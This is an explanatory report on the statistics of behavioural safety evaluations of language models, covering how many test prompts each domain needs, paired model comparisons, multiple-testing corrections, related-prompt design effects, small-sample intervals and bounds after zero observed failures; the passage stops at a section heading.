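# How many test prompts a behavioural evaluation of language models needs, and how to spread them across domains

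## What a probe suite measures and what its size affects

A behavioural probe suite is a collection of test prompts for measuring how often a language model does something unwanted, such as giving dangerous medical advice, flattering a user's delusions or helping with a crime. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. The results are usually percentages, which do not show how many prompts were used. If a model fails equally often on two subjects, but the suite has five prompts on one and five hundred on the other, the sampling error is ten times larger for the subject with five prompts.

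In this report, a *probe* is one test prompt or scenario. A person or program scores the model's response for a behaviour, so a probe needs only the model's output. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the word for a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text.

A *domain* is a group of probes about one subject, behaviour or kind of harm, for which the evaluator reports a separate result. The *failure rate* is the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour under a stated scoring rule. A *general suite* covers many domains with few probes in each, and a *domain-specific suite* puts many probes into one domain. *Breadth* is the number of domains, and *depth* is the number of probes in each. The benchmark in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language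 Models* (2026) is a very shallow general suite, with five prompts in each of five domains, from mathematics to safety. For domain-specific suites, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes a whole suite of scenarios about a single behaviour. Its published results use 100 simulated conversations per suite, with three suites for each pairing of model and behaviour.

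### From one probe to a failure rate

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical public health chatbot during a measles outbreak. In one probe, a user reports measles in the community and asks whether public transport is safe and what precautions to take. The chatbot replies that transport is generally safe for anyone who avoids visibly ill passengers, and recommends hand washing. An epidemiologist checks the reply against two criteria fixed in advance: whether the chatbot asked about the user's vaccination status, and whether its advice suited an airborne disease. The reply fails both, so one response to one probe yields two judgments.

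Suppose the evaluator now runs 100 such probes and 10 responses fail the vaccination criterion. The failure rate depends on whether the evaluator counts responses with the verdict "cannot be determined", which Hollek and colleagues also allow. If five responses received that verdict, the rate is 10% of all responses but 10.5% of those the expert could decide.

The scoring rule can change the figure much more. In Bloom, a second language model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and the reported rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Lowering the threshold to 5 would either raise the rate or leave it unchanged, even though the model under test stayed the same. The judge's scores also need checking. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and those of the best judge,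 Claude Opus 4.1. According to Kaur, a harm rate depends on how the evaluator provokes the behaviour, scores it and samples the responses, as well as on the model.

Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of the model card (the developer's published description) for Anthropic's Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that on four of them (1.2%) the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the share of responses that were harmful is more useful to readers, but they can't calculate it from the published figures.

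### Sampling error in a small example

Take the 100 measles probes again and treat them as a random draw from a much larger stock of questions the public might ask. The observed 10% is a *sample proportion*. Another draw of 100 would probably give a slightly different figure, and the *standard error* is the typical distance between such figures and the true rate. For a proportion p from n independent probes it is

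√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many probes: 400 for 1.5 points.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook approximation extends about two standard errors to each side of the observed rate, which for 10 failures in 100 prompts gives 4.1% to 15.9%. An exact method is better with so few failures, and gives 4.9% to 17.6%. Both intervals include true failure rates of one in twenty and one in seven.

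If a second model, tested on its own 100 probes, also has a true rate of 10%, the two observed rates will still differ by chance, and a test at the usual 5% level will show a significant difference in about one comparison in twenty, which is a *false positive*. If the second model's true rate is 20%, the same test will detect the difference only about half the time. The probability of detecting a real difference of a given size is the test's *power*. For the power to reach the conventional 80%, the second model's true rate would have to be about 25%, so the *minimum detectable difference* of this design is about 15 percentage points. A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't rule out that one model fails twice as often as the other.

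Figures of this size are common. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools, had about 252 runs for each model under each condition and a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 points. The real minimum is somewhat larger, because the runs included three repeats of each configuration, and repeats of the same text provide less information than new text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to set the target difference before they commission a test, using the smallest change that would alter a decision. If the suite already exists, they can do the same calculation in reverse to find the smallest difference it can detect.

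### Four purposes, four designs

An evaluator may use a suite to estimate an overall failure rate, compare two models, bound the failure rate in one domain, or find a previously unknown failure. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends settling the purpose first because it shapes every later decision. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, but this advice applies to them too.

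An overall rate is an average over some population, which the evaluator needs to state. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), which tests design programs written by models, defines its target as the average probability of failure over a random choice of task, generated program and edit to that program. Checking more edits per program changes how much work the evaluation takes and the variance of the estimate, but not the target. The worst case and a certificate for any single program are different targets. The mix of probes in a suite therefore has to match the mix of situations the average is supposed to describe, or the evaluator has to reweight the results. A suite full of prompts chosen because they once made some model fail will overstate the rate in ordinary use.

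In a comparison of two models, the mix of domains matters less than the gap between the models, and giving both the same probes removes one source of noise. Bounding the rate of a harm in one domain requires many probes in that domain, and the upper end of the interval matters most. A suite large enough to bound a rate can be far too small for a comparison. In Kaur's calculations for a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, 299 independent probes are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%. Detecting with 80% power that a new model has halved the rate takes about 3,679 probes for each model, more than ten times as many.

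Discovering failures requires a broad range of prompts, and it helps to adapt them to the model's replies. Gupta and colleagues use this to distinguish two Anthropic tools, Petri and Bloom. Petri can return to an earlier point in a conversation, or write the opening of the model's reply, to explore whatever looks promising. Bloom leaves out those features and runs many scenarios without steering, so that it can measure how often a known behaviour appears. The share of bad conversations in an adaptive search is not a useful failure rate, because the search is steered towards failures. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if each was shaped by the last reply. One reproducible failure is still enough to show that the model can fail in that way, which is the purpose of discovery. Researchers can then write a suite of fixed scenarios to measure how often it does.

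### The fixed set and the population behind it

The standard error above assumes that the 100 probes represent a larger set of possible probes. An evaluator may instead care only about those 100. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They call performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set *generalized accuracy*. They write about correct answers, but the distinction applies equally to failure rates.

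The usual error bar is right for a claim about the population of probes but too wide for a claim about the fixed set. Suppose the model fails half the time on 20 of the 100 probes and never fails on the other 80, so its true failure rate on this set is 10%. If each run uses every probe once, the observed rate will vary by about 2.2 points between runs, purely because the model's answers vary. Averaging enough runs removes that variation. The usual formula gives 3 points because it also includes variation in which probes are chosen, since another 100 from the same population might contain 15 or 26 that the model sometimes fails. Even an evaluator who knew exactly how often the model fails on each probe would face about 2 points of error from the choice of probes when estimating the population's failure rate.

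NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, shows the same pattern in real results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Error bars from the simple average are much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in the population. An average also doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to any single question were more consistent on the table task, but the table questions differed more from one another.

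Results on a fixed set of prompts also vary enough to matter. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, so one-shot testing would have mislabelled about one prompt in thirteen. Sampling each prompt repeatedly fixes this, but it cannot show how the model would behave on probes outside the set.

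Most safety claims concern the population. A reader of a safety report wants to know how the chatbot treats people who ask about measles, more than how it answered 100 particular sentences. But very few suites are random samples from any population. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark questions as a sample from an unspecified distribution, with only one phrasing for each question, although models are sensitive to phrasing. Hollek and colleagues partly address this by generating probes from a formal map of the subject, which gives them an explicit list to sample from. They therefore treat the pass rate across probes as an estimate with sampling error. They attach no error bars to the share of criteria that the model passed, on the ground that it is an exact count. That is true only for the fixed record, because another draw of probes could turn a criterion's pass into a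 fail.

The test prompts also have to come from the right population. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A benchmark's failure rate therefore can't be read as the rate in everyday traffic, however narrow its interval. As Kaur acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks.

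### A fixed budget

Evaluators have limited model calls, money for scoring and time to write probes, but there is no limit to the behaviours they could test. Anthropic says one reason to automate the search is that there are far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand. The table divides 1,000 probes, with one response each, equally among different numbers of domains. It assumes that the probes are independent, the true failure rate is 10% in every domain and each domain has equal weight.

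| Domains | Probes per domain | Standard error of each domain's rate | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 13.4 points | 0.9 points |

The overall rate is equally precise in every row, so a suite of 200 domains can produce a good overall estimate while its results for individual domains are nearly useless. In a domain with five probes, the observed rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and none of these is near the true rate.

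Spending more hours writing probes can also reduce the number of model calls needed for a given precision. In the case of the 20 troublesome probes, 1,000 calls could provide ten responses to each of 100 probes, with a standard error of about 2.1 points in the population rate, or one response to each of 1,000 different probes, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The larger set is clearly better per call, but if an expert needs ten minutes to write and check each probe, it takes about 167 hours of work instead of 17. Automatic generation reduces the hours but can produce probes that are too similar. At a low diversity setting, Bloom produces 50 scenarios by writing ten and altering each of them four times, and these provide less information than 50 independent probes. Scoring requires at least one judge call or one human reading per response. NAAIMES recommends balancing the number of items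 and repeated trials against the budget, with a power calculation where possible, but does not specify which items an evaluator short of money should run first.

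## How many probes a comparison between two models needs

When an evaluator subtracts one model's failure rate from another's, the result carries the sampling error of both. Suppose models A and B each answer their own independent set of probes from one domain. The sets contain n_A and n_B probes, and the true failure rates are p_A and p_B. The variance of a rate is the square of its standard error, and the variances of independent quantities add. The standard error of the difference is therefore

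√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

With 100 probes per model and both rates at 10%, this is 4.2 percentage points, against 3 points for either rate alone.

If the sets differ in size, the smaller one contributes most of the error. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) sent 289 prompts to GPT-4 and 961 different prompts to GPT-5.1, and human annotators labelled the responses. After adjustment for prompt severity, 11.8% of GPT-4's responses and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's contained harmful content. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to +5.1 points, so either model could be several points worse. Splitting the same 1,250 prompts evenly would have cut the standard error by about 16%.

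### Giving both models the same probes

Some probes are hard for almost any model. If A happens to receive more of them than B, A looks worse for a reason that has nothing to do with the models. An evaluator can remove this source of noise by giving both models the same probes and calculating the difference in score on each one. The standard error of the average difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

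where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between the models' scores across probes. When the two standard errors are equal, this simplifies to SE × √(2(1 − r)). If r is zero, pairing gains nothing. If r is 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, which is worth as much as doubling the number of probes. A negative correlation would make the paired error larger, but this is unlikely because models tend to find the same questions difficult.

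The table shows a made-up result for 100 shared probes. Model A fails 10 of them and model B fails 18.

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 8 | 2 |
| A passes | 10 | 80 |

Whether the difference of 8 points is statistically significant depends on whether the analysis uses the pairing. An analysis that ignores it gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value of about 0.10. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models' true rates were equal.) Because the scores have a correlation of 0.54, the paired standard error is only 3.4 points. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 12 probes on which the models disagree. If the models were equally likely to fail, those 12 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would have a probability of 0.04.

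A domain also needs at least six shared probes for the McNemar test to be able to find a difference significant at the 5% level. If one model passes all five probes in a domain and the other fails all five, the p-value is 0.0625. With six probes, the same split gives 0.031.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues gave six models the same 600 public safety prompts and used GPT-5 to grade the responses. Grok-4's response was more severe than the prompt 9.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.099 after correction for multiple comparisons, which is too weak to conclude that the two models differ. An unpaired test on the same counts would have given about 0.26 even without correction.

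*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance and advises developers to publish differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Pairing requires both models' results on each probe, so an outsider who has only two published percentages must use the larger, unpaired error.

### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller combines these quantities in a formula for the number of independent questions that a paired comparison needs:

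n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of questions, or here probes, that both models answer.
- δ is the smallest true difference that the evaluator wants to detect.
- α is the accepted rate of false positives, and z_α/2 is the matching point on the normal curve. For a two-sided test at 5% it is 1.96.
- β is the accepted probability of missing a true difference of size δ, so power is 1 − β. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
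- ω² is the variance, across probes, of the gap between the two models' expected scores. A model's expected score on a probe is its average over many responses. The variance equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where x_A and x_B are the expected scores. The covariance term is where pairing helps.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of single responses around those expected scores.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses that the evaluator samples from each model per probe.

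In Miller's example, the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, with a correlation of 0.5. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so there is no randomness from sampling responses, and both σ² terms are zero. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, which gives

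n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

The value of 1/9 for ω² is an arithmetic error. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores gives a covariance of 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With that value, the example needs about 727 questions.

Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That number depends heavily on there being no response noise. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, each σ² term becomes 1/6, the sum in brackets rises from 1/12 to 5/12, and the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions. Most behavioural probes have this noise, because the evaluator scores a whole written response and can't read a probability off the model. Sampling more responses per question can reduce the σ² terms but not ω².

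When failure rates are near 10%, a comparison needs fewer probes than in Miller's noisy case, because scores that are mostly zero vary less. With one response per probe, the sum in brackets is about 0.18 × (1 − r), where r is again the correlation between observed scores. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 1,570 probes if the scores are uncorrelated or the models receive separate sets. If the correlation is 0.5, it takes about 785.

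### Minimum detectable differences for one domain

Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable difference for an existing suite. The table shows this difference for one domain, assuming a 10% failure rate for model A, one response per probe, 80% power and a two-sided 5% test.

| Probes per model | Separate probes, equal variances | Separate probes, corrected, B worse than A | Shared probes, correlation 0.5, equal variances |
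|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | 23 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 15 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 6 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 4 points | 3 points |

The equal-variance columns use the variance at 10% for both models. This is a good approximation when the difference is small. But with 50 probes the difference is 17 points, so model B's rate would be 27%, where the variance is more than twice as large. The corrected column uses each model's own rate:

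δ = z_α/2 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + z_β × √((p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/n)

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. Because p_B equals p_A + δ, δ appears on both sides of the equation, and the analyst has to try values until the two sides agree. With 50 probes, δ is 23 points, a third more than the simple approximation gives.

The approximation also fails for improvements, because model B can't lower a 10% failure rate by 17 points. With 50 separate probes per model, even a drop from 10% to zero would be significant in an exact test only about 38% of the time. With 400 probes, the smallest detectable improvement is about 5 points, which would halve the failure rate.

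Comparing models on rare harms takes very large samples because the differences in percentage points are tiny. Kaur calculated that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 probes per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also looks for a deterioration, needs 4,670. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has about a 23% chance of detecting such a fall, even with the one-sided test.

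### Differences between domains

Suppose model B is worse than model A on medical advice, and the evaluator wants to know whether the gap is larger there than on legal advice. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences:

(p_B − p_A in medicine) − (p_B − p_A in law)

Testing whether the gap between two models differs across two domains requires four estimated rates instead of two. If the domains have equal numbers of independent probes and similar rates, the difference between the two gaps has twice the variance of the gap in one domain, and the minimum detectable difference is √2 times as large. With 100 separate probes per model in each domain, the minimum rises from about 12 points to about 17. To get back to 12 points, the evaluator needs 200 probes per model in each domain, or four times as many responses as for the original comparison in medicine alone. Giving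 both models the same probes reduces all of these errors, but the variance is still twice that of the gap in one domain.

A gap between two models can be significant in one domain and not in another without good evidence that the gaps differ. Suppose model A fails 10% of 100 probes in each domain, and model B, tested on a separate 100 probes per domain, fails 22% in medicine and 16% in law. The 12-point gap in medicine is significant (p ≈ 0.02) and the 6-point gap in law isn't (p ≈ 0.21). But the two gaps differ by 6 points with a standard error of 7 points, so the data provide almost no evidence that B has a problem specific to medicine.

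### Testing many domains

An evaluator with a general suite may want to compare two models separately in every domain. If the models are identical and the evaluator tests ten domains at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each domain needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

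The stricter threshold raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 2.81. The number of probes needed is proportional to (z_α/2 + z_β)², which rises from 7.8 to 13.3, so each domain needs about 70% more probes for the same power. With 100 probes per domain, the minimum detectable difference rises from 12 points to about 15, by the equal-variance approximation. The number of probes needed per domain grows slowly with the number of tests. With 50 domains, it is a little more than twice the number needed for a single test.

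The *Holm correction*, which Hu and colleagues used for their model comparisons, gives the same protection and loses less power. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Choosing a few comparisons in advance saves more probes. Hu and colleagues chose three comparisons between categories of harm this way, so each needed a 98.3% interval instead of a 95% one, which requires about a third more probes. In their human-labelled data, harmful sexual prompts led to harmful responses in the same category more often than hateful prompts did, by 17.6 points (interval 9.5 to 26.0). The difference between sexual and self-harm prompts was 13.6 points, but with only 106 harmful self-harm prompts against 329 hateful ones, the interval was wider (2.8 to 23.9).

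The main alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is no greater than k × 0.05/m, then declares the results with the k smallest p-values significant. Suppose ten domains give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.09, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.80. Bonferroni and Holm both give two significant differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives five, because the fifth value, 0.024, is below 5 × 0.05/10 = 0.025.

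The number of probes needed to control the false discovery rate depends on how many domains the models truly differ in. If they differ in half of them, each domain needs roughly a quarter more probes than a single test. If they differ in only one in ten, each domain needs about as many probes as with Bonferroni. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when the evaluator is choosing domains to retest with new probes, because the retest will remove most of the errors. Bonferroni or Holm is better when a single false claim would do serious harm, such as a public statement that a competitor's model is unsafe in a named domain. Every correction also makes it harder to detect a domain in which a new model has become worse, so a release decision may justify a weaker correction and more follow-up tests.

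### Related probes

All the sample sizes so far are for independent probes. Many suites contain families of related probes, such as the same request with different names or several questions about one document. If a model fails one member of a family, it is more likely to fail the others, so each extra member gives less information than an unrelated probe would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

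1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of probes in each family and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that lies between families. The design effect is the factor by which the relationship between probes multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of probes by it gives the *effective number of probes*. With ten probes per family and ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 probes are worth about 53 independent ones. Kaur gives the case of 25 probes per family with the same ρ, where the effective number is only 29% of the nominal one. To plan a comparison, the evaluator multiplies the n from Miller's formula by the design effect.

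*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the loss on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school mathematics template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, changing only the number of templates they came from, and recorded how much a small model's score varied between draws. The table also shows how often the usual 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

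| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The width of the usual interval stayed near 13.5 points, while the true spread more than tripled. About three quarters of the variance lay between templates (ρ ≈ 0.74), so ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7 and an effective sample of 13 problems. Going from five to ten variants per template therefore doubles the number of problems but lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

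The design effect predicts that the standard deviation will rise by a factor of 2.8, the square root of 7.7, but it rose by a factor of 3.5. The formula describes sampling from a very large pool, but GSM-Symbolic has only 250 templates. A draw of 100 covers much of that pool, so the error in estimating the pool's average started out smaller than the formula assumes. When Qiu corrected for the share of the pool used, the predicted factor was 3.49, against 3.52 measured on held-out questions. The uncorrected formula is still right for claims about all similar templates someone might write.

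Related tasks aren't always so similar. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.035. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 chosen at random. Both benchmarks measure ability, so neither value of ρ can be carried over to a behavioural suite, but they show how widely ρ can vary. Bloom's 50 low-diversity scenarios, which form ten families of five, would be worth about 36 independent ones if ρ were 0.1 and about 13 if it were 0.74.

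An analyst can adjust for families after the test with *clustered standard errors*, which account for the correlation between scores within each family. Miller applied them to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. In a paired comparison, the analyst clusters the differences between the models' scores instead of the scores themselves. ρ is then the correlation between differences within a family, which may be lower than the correlation between scores because subtracting largely removes the effect of a passage that is hard for both models.

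Clustered methods need enough families to estimate how much families differ. In Qiu's tests, an interval from resampling whole families covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with a single family. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to 93–98% for scores based on a single attempt. Results from three earlier systems were enough to estimate ρ on SWE-bench. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu advises a pilot with at least 15 source questions. ρ should be estimated from variation within domains, because a suite with fixed domains doesn't draw a new mix of domains each time.

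### Prompts or responses

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. In the older Claude 2 model card, Anthropic flagged four of 328 prompts but did not report the number of bad responses. Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. If one bad response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

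Even if the card had reported that number, an analyst couldn't treat the 1,640 responses as independent. The card noted that one of the four flagged prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, while most prompts apparently never did, which suggests a high ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect for five responses would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would give only as much information as about 547 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this when comparing the next model with Claude 2 would overstate the precision and might report noise as an improvement. A report can avoid this by giving the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, and the number of failures counted both by prompt and by response.

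### When every probe has the same wording

If a suite uses one wording for a whole domain and changes only the details, the domain has only one family, and no amount of data from the suite can show how much the result depends on that wording. Psychologists call the resulting error the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Researchers commit it when they test a particular set of words and then generalise to the language as if the choice of words made no difference.

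*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman (1964). Two researchers study whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when there is actually no difference. Each picks a small random set of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. One set happens to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs, so the researchers get significant results in opposite directions. Testing more people would only make each researcher more confident. Similarly, two laboratories could compare the same two models, each using a single medical template of its own filled with a thousand symptoms, and reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer.

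Ball and colleagues found that wording strongly affected how accurately GPT-4, an older model, counted how often a word appeared in a list. They ran 500 trials for each condition. With ten-item lists, GPT-4 was right 89.0% of the time when the question came before the list and 96.6% when it came after. With 15 items, the same change raised accuracy from 61.2% to 88.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials at 89% is only 2.7 points, because it accounts for the choice of list but not the choice of wording. Ball and colleagues therefore describe such a margin as a lower bound.

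The experiment tested one model on an arithmetic task, so it doesn't show how often a change of wording would reverse a comparison between two models. Pairing removes any effect of wording that is the same for both models, but not the difference when the effect is larger for one. To measure that difference, the evaluator has to include many wordings in each domain and treat each as a family. For a fixed number of responses, filling in 100 templates once each is better than filling in one template 100 times.

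### Intervals for small samples

Most of the calculations above treat an observed rate as normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, and Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 evaluations of each size per rate, or 80,000 in all. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

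With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the observed scores, also gave intervals that were too narrow. These results are averages over all possible rates, but safety evaluators usually work with failure rates near zero, where the normal interval performs worst. A direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives the coverage in particular cases for both the normal interval and the Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

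| Probes | True failure rate | Coverage of normal 95% interval | Coverage of Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 96% |
| 50 | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 10% | 93% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 92% |

With 100 probes and a failure rate of 10%, the choice of interval method hardly matters. At a rate of 1%, the normal interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time, mainly because it has zero width when the model fails none of the probes.

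The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which can be far from the true rate in a small sample. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p. For 1 failure in 20 probes, the normal interval runs from an impossible −4.6% to 14.6%, and the Wilson interval from 0.9% to 23.6%. For 10 failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, close to the exact interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one because exact intervals are wider than they need to be.

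Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. After k failures in n probes, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers its middle 95%. To compare two models, the analyst draws several thousand values from each model's distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If the models answered the same probes, they recommend a version that also estimates the correlation between the two models' scores.

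Bowyer and colleagues also simulated families of related questions. With few questions, clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the families had the right coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage because it had also generated the simulated data. When the true rates came from other distributions, its coverage stayed close to the target, while the other methods still performed poorly in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a sample size above which the normal interval becomes safe, since that depends on the data. The better methods take only a few lines of code, so an evaluator with small domains has little reason to use the normal interval.

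## What a domain with no observed failures shows

If a model passes every probe in a domain, the zero-width normal interval is no help, but one formula shows how large the true failure rate could still be. A model with a true failure rate of p passes a single random probe with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent probes with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 5% of the time therefore has a 36% chance of passing 20 probes in a row (0.95²⁰).

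### Upper bounds and the rule of three

The 95% upper bound after a clean result is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). This equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths among more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This is within about 1% of the exact bound when n is at least 3.

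The table gives the bounds for four domain sizes, and the probability that a model with a true failure rate of 1% or 0.1% would pass every probe.

| Probes, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean result at 1% | Chance of a clean result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | almost 0% | 12% |

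These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, or 0.92% for 400 probes, so a report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

Combining upper bounds from several domains can mislead because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism of the rule of three compounds. Suppose a model passes all 20 probes in each of ten domains. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% for each domain, but the average of the ten rates can't plausibly be that high, because the model would then almost certainly have failed at least one of the 200 probes. The 95% upper bound on the average is 1.5%.

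The bound also leaves out what the evaluator knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge and using the full range of plausible rates, because a deliberately cautious bound may backfire in later decisions. For example, an evaluator might start with a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has an average failure rate of 1% and puts 95% of the probability below 3.0%. After 20 clean probes, the 95% point falls to 2.5%. This is far below the 13.9% bound, but nearly all of the difference comes from the starting distribution, so the evaluator needs to justify that choice.

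### How much a clean result should change belief

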